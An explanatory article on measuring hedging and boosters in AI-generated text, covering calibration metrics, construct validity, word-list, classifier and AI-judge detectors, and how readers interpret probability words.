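# Measuring hedging in AI-generated text: validity as a sign of confidence, calibration and drift

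## Hedges, confidence and what a measure could stand for

Hedging is the use of words and phrases that weaken a writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "perhaps" and "it seems". Boosters, such as "clearly" and "definitely", strengthen that commitment. "The bridge may be unsafe" commits its writer to less than "The bridge is unsafe", and "The bridge is clearly unsafe" commits its writer to more. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both hedges and boosters. Researchers score the use of these words by matching the text against a word list, training a classifier, or having another AI model act as judge. Any such score is a hedging measure, and its target is the quantity its builder wants it to stand for. Most of the difficulty in measuring hedging comes from the target, because a score that tracks one target well can be useless for another.

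The linguist George Lakoff began the study of hedges in 1973. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) summarises his view as being that membership of a category is a matter of degree, and that hedges can make things "fuzzier" or "less fuzzy". This is broader than what people now count as hedging in model output. Bruce Fraser's later account, in which hedging lets speakers indicate how far they commit themselves to the truth of a statement, is closer to the current use.

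Researchers still disagree about which words count as hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) gives "somewhat" and "possibly" as examples of hedging language. "Possibly" lowers commitment, but "somewhat" need not, since a pharmacologist can be entirely sure that a drug is somewhat effective. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) coded answers on three levels. "I think" and "might" made an answer hedged, "definitely" made it assertive, and "likely" and "generally" made it qualified, the middle level, which was also the default for a plain statement. So "The drug likely works" got the same code as "The drug works", although most word lists would separate them.

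### Why score the words at all

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities are the obvious place to look for confidence, but many vendors do not provide them. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) note in *Pinocchio* that many closed models, including GPT, return no log-probabilities, the form in which software usually reports these probabilities. Anthropic's developer documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists the setting that requests them as "Ignored". Microsoft has listed the same setting as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models. Availability can also change between versions, which makes versions harder to compare. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user on Google's developer forum reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log-probabilities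 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Log-probabilities can be unavailable even when a model's weights are published. Sadi and colleagues studied five open-weight models through a cloud service, got empty log-probability fields on every call, and had to read uncertainty from the text.

Methods that need only the generated text are called "black-box". Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, sort them into five families: asking the model to state its confidence, sampling many answers, using explanations, using several models, and hybrids. Counting hedges is similar to the first family, but it needs nothing from the model beyond the answer. It takes almost no compute and works on existing text, including text from models that nobody can run any more.

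The words are also worth scoring because they are what users read, which would remain true even if every vendor published its probabilities. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* that a model's internal certainty is hidden from users, who have only the wording to go on.

### The vocabulary of confidence

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often claims made with that confidence are true. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of them.

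Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the failure. The evaluator sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 of them right (70%), then gives 50 at 60% and gets 30 right (60%). The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

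AUROC measures how well a score orders answers, regardless of the level of confidence. It is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. If two wrong answers have doubt scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score that orders answers at random gets 0.5.

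A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60% sure" to every claim has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. A proper scoring rule accounts for both calibration and discrimination, since its expected value is best only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The best known is the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), where lower is better. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, stating 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, and stating 0.9 gives 0.25.

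Intrinsic confidence is a model's own confidence in a claim, which researchers usually estimate by sampling. If a model answers "Canberra" in nine of ten separate attempts at a question, its estimated intrinsic confidence in that answer is 0.9. Verbalized confidence is the number a model gives when someone asks how sure it is, as in "I am 85% sure." Asking takes much less computation than sampling, but the two kinds of confidence don't always match. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated signal, followed by agreement between samples, the model's hedged wording and, last, its stated numbers.

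### Five targets for one score

People want a hedging measure to capture different things, depending on how they use it. Someone deciding which answers to check by hand wants the score to track correctness. A researcher studying whether a model's wording reflects its uncertainty wants the score to track intrinsic confidence. Someone worried that people rely too heavily on chatbots wants it to track how certain the text sounds to a reader. This is usually called decisiveness and is scored from 0 to 1 for each sentence. When decisiveness matches intrinsic confidence, the model is faithfully calibrated, whether or not its claims are true. An editor of medical summaries wants the score to reflect the strength of the evidence in the source. Someone comparing rewrites of a text or versions of a product wants to measure how one of these quantities changes. Epistemic drift is a change, across rewrites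 or versions, in how well the expressed certainty matches the evidence or accuracy behind it.

Suppose a model writes "The drug probably works" after reading a review that rates the evidence as highly certain. The model endorses the claim that the drug works in 19 of 20 fresh samples. Readers of the sentence put the chance that the drug works at about 70% on average. The drug does work, and the model's previous draft read "The drug works." A hedging measure gives the new sentence a certainty of 0.7.

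| Target | In the example | Is 0.7 right? |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty a reader perceives | About 0.7 | Yes |
| The model's intrinsic confidence | 0.95 | No, too low |
| Strength of the evidence in the source | High | No, the wording is too weak |
| Correctness of the claim | True | One sentence cannot settle it |
| Change since the last draft | From "works" to "probably works" | The direction is right; drift depends on whether the evidence changed |

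The row on evidence rests on a convention from medicine. Medical reviewers grade the certainty of evidence with a system called GRADE, and *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* sets out the wording for each grade. A treatment "reduces" a risk when certainty is high, "probably reduces" it when certainty is moderate, and "may reduce" it when certainty is low. *There is life beyond the statistical significance* reports that Cochrane, the organisation best known for such reviews, has adopted a scheme of this kind. If the review in the example had graded its evidence as moderate, "probably" would have been the right word, even if a later trial had shown that the drug does nothing.

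Checking a score against correctness requires many sentences. If 90 of 100 claims that score 0.7 are true, the score is 0.2 too low as a probability. It may still rank claims well if those that score 0.5 are true less often.

Ghafouri and colleagues found this split when they tested a score of their own. They trained a version of GPT-4o to rate how assertive a text is, then had 467 Americans rate explanations that GPT models had written for true-or-false verdicts on political statements. Across all explanations, the trained score had a rank correlation of 0.593 with the human ratings and 0.054 with the model's internal certainty. (The paper's running text gives 0.55 and 0.064.) On those figures, the score is a fair measure of perceived certainty but does not measure the model's internal certainty.

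Both numbers need some care. The experimenters had asked GPT-4o to rewrite each explanation in a less assertive and a more assertive version, which widened the range of wording and made agreement with human raters easier to get. Within each version alone, the correlation with human ratings was between 0.048 and 0.400. The rewriting was also bound to weaken the other correlation, between wording and internal certainty, because it changed the wording but not the certainty behind the verdict. On explanations that had not been rewritten, that correlation was 0.3, which is low but not zero. The "internal certainty" was itself a statistically adjusted verbalized score, so even the 0.3 correlation is between the hedging measure and another imperfect stand-in.

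### Construct validity

Psychologists were asking whether a test measures what it is said to measure long before computer scientists faced the same problem. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, discuss an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if someone says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, and the correlation is consistent with both claims. Other evidence might help to decide between them. The scores also correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Proneness to anxiety is a construct, an attribute that nobody observes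 directly, and construct validity is the degree to which the scores deserve to be read as measurements of it.

Cronbach and Meehl held that construct validation is necessary whenever no available criterion is fully adequate. If a hedging score is meant to predict correctness on factual questions, it can be checked against the answer key. If it is meant to reflect a model's intrinsic confidence, it needs construct validation, because no such criterion exists. Repeated sampling, token probabilities and the confidence levels a model states as numbers all bear on its intrinsic confidence, but they do not agree with one another.

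In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas into computing, where they argue that people tend to confuse a construct with the number used to represent it. They list seven aspects of construct validity. For hedging, four questions are useful.

First, the score should correlate with other measures of its target and predict what the target ought to predict. Jacobs and Wallach warn that measures can agree because they share a flaw. Commercial software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending defines reoffending as a new arrest. It would probably agree well with other software that uses the same definition, and the agreement would hide the fact that arrests are not the same as crimes. Similarly, two hedge lists that share most of their words will agree because of that overlap, whether or not they measure the target.

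The score should also be independent of things it is not meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl mention a reasoning test in which scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question was. This closely resembles the hedging problem, because a cautious manner of answering affected a measure of something else. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) shows how large such effects can be. In one study it reanalyses, schoolchildren rated one another. Ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with ratings of honesty, a different trait, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so the method of measurement mattered far more than the trait. An AI judge that scores both "confidence" and "quality" in the same pass could easily produce the same pattern.

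A hedging measure also needs to be stable across settings. If "I think" goes with high confidence in trivia and low confidence in medicine, no single value for "I think" will be right in both. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. They computed the average intrinsic confidence behind each phrase on part of a dataset, then used it to predict the model's confidence in new sentences that contained the phrase. On new questions from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets it was between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. However, a measure should still change when its target changes, so a score that stays the same while a model grows less sure has failed.

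Consequences of use are the least statistical of the four. Jacobs and Wallach describe models that American health providers used to find the patients with the greatest care needs. The models predicted costs, on the assumption that needier patients cost more, but costs also depend on access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such model picked for extra help were Black, which Jacobs and Wallach contrast with the country's large racial health disparities. Similarly, a publisher that preferred AI summaries with few hedges because it thought they were more reliable would reward any summary that overstated its source. Training a model on the score is riskier still, because the model can learn to produce hedges that don't reflect uncertainty.

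Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to state how much validity a test has for a named construct, rather than simply conclude that the test "is valid". Language-model researchers have been slow to follow this advice, judging by *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and called for better practice in establishing what benchmarks measure.

### Reliability is a different property

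Reliability concerns whether a measurement repeats. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes the two by type of error, with random errors harming reliability and systematic ones harming validity. A word list is perfectly reliable in the narrow sense that it gives the same score every time it is run on the same text, even if every word on the list is badly chosen.

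Sadi and colleagues had models answer 142 factual questions, each posed once in full and once with a key detail missing. Two raters marked the answers and agreed closely on which were correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.853 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). The rubric required them to treat a reply that only asked for the missing detail as an abstention. Sadi and colleagues report that, among the answers both raters scored, both had wrongly marked all 19 such replies as incorrect. An audit of the full data then reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

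The hedging codes themselves are the other example. Agreement between the raters rose from a kappa of 0.498 to 1.0 after they reread their definitions and scored the column again, as their protocol allowed. Despite this perfect agreement, the codes predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of only 0.56.

### Matching totals without information

A model's hedging rate can match its error rate even if its hedges don't mark the answers it gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 40 wrong and hedges 40. The two rates are equal, but all 40 hedges could be on answers it got right.

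Of the 40 hedged answers, 24 are right and 16 are wrong. Of the 60 unhedged answers, 36 are right and 24 are wrong. Both groups are right 60% of the time, so a reader who double-checks only the hedged answers does no better, on average, than one who checks 40 answers at random.

The totals alone could not have revealed this, because they fit very different arrangements:

| Where the 40 hedges fall | Hedged, right | Hedged, wrong | Unhedged, right | Unhedged, wrong | AUROC |
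|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 24 | 16 | 36 | 24 | 0.50 |
| Only on wrong answers | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Only on right answers | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0.17 |

For a yes-or-no hedge, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of wrong answers with a hedge and the share of right answers with one. In the example, 16 of the 40 wrong answers and 24 of the 60 right answers have a hedge. Both shares are 40%, so the AUROC is 0.5.

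ECE can also miss the problem if the groups are too coarse. A crude but simple scoring counts an unhedged answer as confidence 1 and a hedged one as confidence 0. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.6, so an evaluator who puts all 100 answers in one group finds an error of zero. Splitting the same answers into two groups gives a gap of 0.6 for hedged answers and 0.4 for unhedged ones, and an ECE of 0.48.

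Comparisons over time can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the next version of the model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong and hedges 30, of which 21 are right. Hedged and unhedged answers are then both right 70% of the time. Yet errors and hedges have both fallen since the previous version, so a chart of the two would seem to prove that hedging follows accuracy. The hedging rate may be a decent measure of how often each version errs, but it is still useless for choosing which answers to doubt.

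Real data can show the reverse, where the totals do not match but the hedges still carry some information. The rates that Sadi and colleagues published imply that their models hedged about 17% of the answers they attempted and got about 44% wrong. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

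## Detecting hedges in text

Word lists, trained classifiers and AI judges all have to cope with words that are hedges in one sentence and something else in the next. This invented paragraph contains most of the usual difficulties:

> Patients may stop the tablets at any time. After six weeks, every patient could climb the stairs unaided. One critic had called the drug "perhaps a placebo", and the trial proved him wrong. The drug is not clearly better than exercise. It lowers blood pressure, although it possibly raises the risk of falls.

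A careful reader would find two hedges in the passage. "Not clearly" weakens the claim that the drug beats exercise, and "possibly" weakens the claim about falls but not the claim about blood pressure in the same sentence. The writer isn't hedging with the other three words. "May" gives permission, "could" describes an ability, and "perhaps" belongs to a critic the writer thinks was wrong.

### Word lists

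Computing researchers took lists of hedge words from linguistics, where Lakoff had begun the study of hedges. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) mentions a 2004 study that used a hand-made list to find speculative sentences in biomedical abstracts. Pei and Jurgens (2021) took the hedge words for *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* from a 2005 work by the linguist Ken Hyland, who studies academic writing.

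van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, published a short list with all its matching rules. They had four models judge personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, and wanted to know whether the models' explanations became more tentative when the same dilemma was told differently. An asterisk stands for any ending:

- **Hedges:** seem\*, appear\*, might, could, may, perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely, unclear, uncertain
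- **Boosters:** clearly, obviously, definitely, certainly, undoubtedly, unquestionably, absolutely

The procedure has four steps.

1. Remove any verdict label from the start of the text, ignore capital letters, and count the words. Drop texts of fewer than 20 words, where a single marker would move the score too much.
2. Match each entry at word boundaries, so that "may" does not match inside "maybe". For an entry with an asterisk, match every word that begins with those letters, such as "seems" and "seemingly".
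3. Discard a match if "not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor" occurs within the three words before it.
4. Subtract the number of hedges from the number of boosters, divide by the word count and multiply by 100.

The invented paragraph has 53 words. The rules find four hedges ("may", "could", "perhaps" and "possibly") and no boosters, so the score is −7.5 per 100 words. Only "possibly" is a correct match. The negation rule rightly keeps "clearly" from counting as a booster, but it doesn't count "not clearly" as a hedge. The hedge list in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) avoids this by including whole phrases such as "not clearly", "not certain" and "not sure".

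The same rules cause other errors. They ignore capital letters, so they count "May" in "The trial ended in May" as a hedge. The pattern "appear\*" also matches "appearance". In "It does not hurt and may help", the "not" falls within three words of "may" and cancels a real hedge. "I'm not entirely sure" scores zero because none of its words is on either list. The rules also count hedges inside quotations. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accepted this because their models rarely quoted anything, but counting quoted hedges would be a poor choice for news summaries.

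The choice of words to count matters as much as the rules. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, then read 200 random occurrences and found no hedges. The models used the words to give moral verdicts, such as "Your reaction is reasonable". They occurred between 0.16 and 0.43 times per 100 words, whereas the largest average shift in the final score was 0.082. If these words had been counted, a modest change in how often the models wrote "reasonable" could have obscured the result.

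Other researchers use longer lists. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses 70 hedging and 65 certainty expressions, including "somewhat", "relatively" and "must", and some lists come from a model's own reasoning traces. A longer list finds more hedges but still misses many. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, tested this while building software that checks whether an AI system's stored notes preserve the doubts in their source. He wrote a set of unusual hedged and attributed phrasings and added forty terms to his list to catch them. Recall, the share of true cases that a detector finds, rose from 25% to 92% on that set. On 14 similar phrasings written afterwards it was 14%, and three more rounds of additions raised it only to 29%. A list of explicit negation words had 94% recall on text it was not built from, because English has far fewer ways to say "not" than to express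 doubt.

Matching text against a word list takes little computation, is repeatable, and shows which words produced a score. It suits very large collections or tasks where a false match does little harm. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to screen papers for a medical review. If the model's stated confidence is low or medium, or its response matches one of ten patterns such as "borderline" or "hard to say", the system prompts it to reconsider, so a false match adds only one extra call.

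### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, researchers collect sentences, have raters label them, train a model on most of them, and keep the rest for testing. Labelling takes most of the effort. Once trained, a small classifier needs little compute to run, and its scores stay comparable from year to year because its weights do not change.

The CoNLL-2010 competition, which drew 23 teams, did much to establish hedge detection as a task for automated systems. Its biology data included 14,541 training sentences. Two linguists independently marked the hedges and the words each hedge applied to, and a chief annotator settled their differences. For example, in "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the thickening is a fact and only the cystitis is in doubt. The annotators marked the whole phrase "raises the question of" because none of its words is a hedge on its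 own.

Deciding whether a biology sentence contained a hedge was fairly easy. The best system had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a detector's matches that are right) and recall. Marking exactly which words were in doubt was much harder, with a best F1 of 57.3. To get credit on this task, a system had to get both the hedge and the boundaries of the words in doubt exactly right.

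On Wikipedia sentences, where the best F1 was 60.2, Farkas and colleagues were instead looking for "weasel words", which give an impression of substance without a source, as in "Some people claim". Their examples include "clearly" and "obviously", because these can hide a lack of evidence. A system trained on those labels could treat such boosters as signs of uncertainty. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia's editors, but someone measuring how committed a writer sounds would need to count boosters as signs of commitment.

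Pei and Jurgens moved from finding hedges to rating degrees of certainty. Trained raters scored scientific findings from news stories and abstracts on a six-point scale. Their agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. The number of hedges in a sentence correlated only moderately with its rating, with an absolute value of 0.55. Even that may overstate the relationship, since Pei and Jurgens chose the first thousand sentences so that half contained a hedge. A word list would also miss sentences such as "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which is plainly uncertain but contains no hedge word.

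Pei and Jurgens then trained SciBERT, a language model built for scientific text, to predict the ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the raters' scores, and 0.57 on a random sample of findings. For a simple model based on which words occurred, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.44. Pei and Jurgens also had raters label what each sentence was uncertain about. Doubt about whether something is true lowered the overall rating sharply, while doubt about a number, as in "approximately 250 individuals", lowered it only a little. A count of hedges that gives "approximately" and "possibly" equal weight misses this difference.

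Classifiers often do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, which is partly why Ghafouri and colleagues built their assertiveness measure. They gathered 800 texts from five sources, including Reddit arguments, newspaper comments and model-written explanations, and had 14 coders score their assertiveness from 0 to 10. Pei and Jurgens' SciBERT model had a mean squared error (on standardised scores) of 0.83 on text from its training source and between 1.56 and 2.31 on the other four. Ghafouri and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o averaged about 1.08 on sources held out of its training. A later version, built on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged about 0.87 and stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 on all five sources.

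The SciBERT models are also poor at detecting increases in certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited scientific sentences to sound more or less certain. The classifiers' scores changed for the weaker versions but barely changed for the stronger ones. One classifier gave "These findings suggested" a 0.997 probability of being certain, so the score could barely rise for "These findings strongly support", which got 0.999. Such a classifier could wrongly indicate that a rewrite had preserved an author's caution.

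### AI judges

Ghafouri and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models the same scoring instructions as the human coders. An AI judge works from instructions without fine-tuning. Its simplest task is to list the hedges in a sentence. The worked examples in Liu and Cohan's prompt for this task include "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind", phrases that hardly anyone would think to put on a premade list of hedges.

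Kwon compared this approach with his word list on 200 sentences that experts had annotated for hedging. Precision was about the same, at 0.96 for the model and 0.97 for the list, but recall was 0.79 for the model and 0.62 for the list. The model had to quote the words that supported each answer, and the software discarded any answer whose quotation was not in the sentence. This test and a similar one on attribution took 400 calls and cost $0.157 in total, or about 40 cents per thousand sentences.

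A judge can also look for doubt about one claim at a time, which helps when a sentence hedges only some of its claims. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) paired each medical finding with its sentence and asked a Gemini model to identify hedges about that finding only, at a total cost of about $1. In 11 cases the model returned "difficult to assess", which the researchers removed because it referred mostly to image quality.

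**Absolute scoring** asks the judge how certain one text sounds, for example from 0 to 1. Each text gets its own score, which is convenient for large collections, but small differences tend to disappear. Belem and colleagues made 100 sentences more certain and another 100 less certain, then asked GPT-5.4 nano to score them along with the originals. The median difference in score was about zero. They suspect that the model had no reference point for its scale.

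In **pairwise scoring**, the judge reads two texts and picks the one that sounds more certain. The same small model was right on 69 of the strengthened sentences and 52 of the weakened ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a larger model, was right on 91 and 99 when it wrote out its reasoning first, so part of the gain came from the larger model and the reasoning rather than from the comparison. But on pairs that were meant to sound equally certain, the larger model found 73 ties without reasoning and only 62 with it, because it gave too much weight to trivial differences when it reasoned.

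Pairwise scores also depend on which text comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries, then swapped the order. Between 24% and 53% of the choices flipped. The models were judging quality, so the rate could well be different for judgements of certainty. The bias also varies between models. On one set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 order-affected verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 142 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the 908 from Claude Haiku 4.5, 794 favoured whichever text came second.

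The usual remedy for order effects is to ask the judge twice, once with the texts in each order. Belem and colleagues label the texts A and B, without saying which is the original, and offer five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. If the two answers favour the same text but differ in strength, they keep the weaker one. If the answers favour different texts, they record a tie. They also checked the judge against human raters. Allowing ties alone can increase disagreement between the two orders, as it did in six of eight settings when Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to a simple quality comparison. When they had the judge compare summaries criterion by criterion, an "Equal" option together with a written analysis reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%.

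Absolute scores also have order effects. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a judge that picks a score from a list may favour certain positions in the list. The paper proposes running the judge several times and reordering the options so that each score appears equally often in each position.

Pairwise judging is best for comparing a text with its own rewrite. It is awkward for ranking a collection, since 100 texts make 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. A judge's scores can also shift when the vendor updates the model, so tracking change over time requires a fixed version. The judge has to be asked about certainty, because judges asked about quality can mark an answer down for hedging.

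Here is the invented paragraph again, with scores for all three methods. The word-list column comes from applying the rules above. The other scores are made up to show how such systems can behave, on a scale from 0 (very uncertain) to 1 (fully certain).

| Sentence | Word list | Classifier | Judge, scoring each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients may stop the tablets… | 1 hedge | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| …every patient could climb the stairs… | 1 hedge | 0.8 | 1.0 |
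| One critic had called the drug "perhaps a placebo"… | 1 hedge | 0.6 | 1.0 for each of two claims |
| The drug is not clearly better than exercise. | Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It lowers blood pressure, although it possibly raises… | 1 hedge | 0.5 | 1.0 for blood pressure, 0.4 for falls |

The classifier gives the last sentence a single score, which is wrong for both of the claims in that sentence. Its lower scores for "may" and the quoted "perhaps" are typical of a system that has learned to associate those words with doubt. The fourth sentence is also hard for people to score, because it could be a weak claim that the drug is better or a firm claim that nobody has shown that it is better.

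Suppose a judge compares a text with a rewrite that drops "possibly", to produce a pairwise score. With the original as text A, the verdict is "Clearly B". With the order reversed, it is "Slightly A". Both verdicts favour the rewrite, so the combined verdict is that the rewrite sounds slightly more certain. If the second verdict had been "Slightly B", the result would have been a tie.

### Hedges per word, sentence, claim or answer

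A count of hedges needs a denominator, such as words, sentences, claims or answers. The paragraph's two true hedges amount to 3.8 per 100 words. They appear in two of its five sentences (40%) and apply to two of its seven claims (29%). If the whole paragraph counts as one answer, 100% of its answers contain a hedge.

A rate per word falls when a text gets longer for unrelated reasons. Another 53 words of background would halve this rate to 1.9 without making the writer any more certain. Such rates can also be hard to picture. The shift of 0.082 that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found equals roughly one more booster, or one fewer hedge, in every 13 of their explanations.

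Counting the answers that contain a hedge has the opposite problem, because longer answers are more likely to contain one. If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of containing a hedge, 10% of one-sentence answers will have one, compared with 88% of twenty-sentence answers. A model that started writing longer answers would therefore appear less confident, even if it hedged at the same rate per sentence.

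Rates per sentence depend less on length, but a sentence that is only partly hedged still counts as fully hedged. Claims are usually the best unit, because each claim can be true or false and a model's confidence can vary from one claim to the next. The text must first be split into claims, though, and any mistakes in splitting it carry over into the score. For short factual answers that each make a single claim, counting answers gives the same result and is much simpler.

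### Validating a detector

A tool's name may not match what it detects. *HedgingLanguage*, a scorer in the evaluation toolkit Arthur Bench, measures how similar each model output is to one reference sentence. The default is "As an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions, emotions, or beliefs." The scorer uses BERTScore, which compares a language model's numerical representations of the words in the two texts. This may be a fair way to find stock disclaimers, but the default sentence contains no hedge, and a hedged sentence such as "The bridge is probably safe" bears little resemblance to it. Users can supply a different reference sentence, but only one.

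To check a hedge detector, people need to label some text by hand and compare their labels with its output. The text should come from the same models and the same kind of task as the study itself. It should also include passages in which the detector found nothing, so that people can find the hedges it missed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's check of 200 occurrences was a sensible way to decide which words to leave out, but this kind of check cannot reveal hedges that were never on the list.

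At least two raters should label the sample separately, following written rules on cases such as quotations and "not clearly". Their agreement shows how well defined the task is. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, three of the researchers labelled 150 pairs of sentences. Their agreement beyond chance was about 0.74 for pairs with an intended change in certainty and about 0.22 for pairs without one. If people cannot agree on the pairs without an intended change, a detector's mistakes on those pairs are weak evidence that it performs badly.

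Chance-corrected measures of agreement, such as kappa, can mislead when one label is rare. In another check by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, two raters decided whether each of 100 edited dilemmas had changed in the intended way. One said yes to all 100 and the other to 98. They agreed 98% of the time, but kappa was zero, because two raters who said yes that often would agree 98% of the time by chance. Hedges are rare in many kinds of text, so it helps to report raw agreement, kappa and how often each rater used each label.

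Once the raters have settled their differences, researchers can score the detector against their labels. In the invented paragraph, one of the word list's four matches is right, so precision is 0.25. It matched one of the two true hedges, so recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.33. A real test needs hundreds of sentences that the builder did not use to choose words or adjust a prompt.

Precision also depends on how common hedges are in the sample. Suppose a detector finds 80% of hedged sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Its precision is 0.94 if half the sentences are hedged but 0.64 if only a tenth are. Kwon's word list had a precision of 0.97 on the balanced sample and 0.89 on the larger test set, where hedges occurred at their natural rate.

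Anyone comparing models should calculate the detector's precision and recall separately for each one. If a detector finds 80% of one model's hedges and 60% of another's, the second model will seem to hedge a quarter less even if the two hedge equally often.

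## Turning hedge words into degrees of confidence

A count of hedges can rank answers from least to most hedged, which is enough for AUROC. But it gives "very likely" and "doubtful" the same weight, and it doesn't provide the confidence between 0 and 1 that ECE and the Brier score require for each answer. To test calibration, researchers have to convert the wording into such a number.

Researchers turn hedge words into degrees of confidence in three ways. Some look up each phrase in a table of human ratings. Others train a model, called a mapper, to predict how confident a whole sentence sounds. A third approach is to give each phrase a distribution over degrees of confidence, which also shows how much readers disagree about the phrase.

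### How people read probability words

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), where he argued for fixing the meaning of such words in advance.

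Psychologists later collected numerical ratings from larger groups. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined three such studies and a meta-analysis into a table of 115 phrases, averaging 336 ratings each. "Almost certain" has a value of 0.92, "very likely" 0.85, "likely" 0.66, "possible" 0.46 and "unlikely" 0.20.

These averages hide a lot of disagreement. In one of the studies behind the table, published by Ruth Beyth-Marom in 1982, the middle half of the readings of "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85. So about a quarter of readers took the word to mean little better than even odds, and another quarter took it to mean at least 85%. Ratings of whole sentences also vary, as in two examples that Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) published in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*

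| Wording | Readings | Who gave them |
|---|---|---|
| "serious possibility" | 0.20 to 0.80 | Kent's colleagues, full range |
| "likely" | 0.55 to 0.85 | Beyth-Marom's readers, middle half |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been…" | 0.45 to 0.65 | Five crowdworkers, full range |
| "I would say…" | 0.55 to 0.70 | Five crowdworkers, full range |

The last two ranges are narrow partly because Tao and colleagues kept only sentences on which enough of their raters agreed.

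Combining studies can also produce odd values. In the table from Duan and colleagues, "certain" is at 0.96 and "absolutely certain" is at 0.92, even though the second phrase is stronger. This is probably because the studies used different scales. In one, people rated phrases from 1 to 7, and Duan and colleagues rescaled those ratings to run from 0 to 1.

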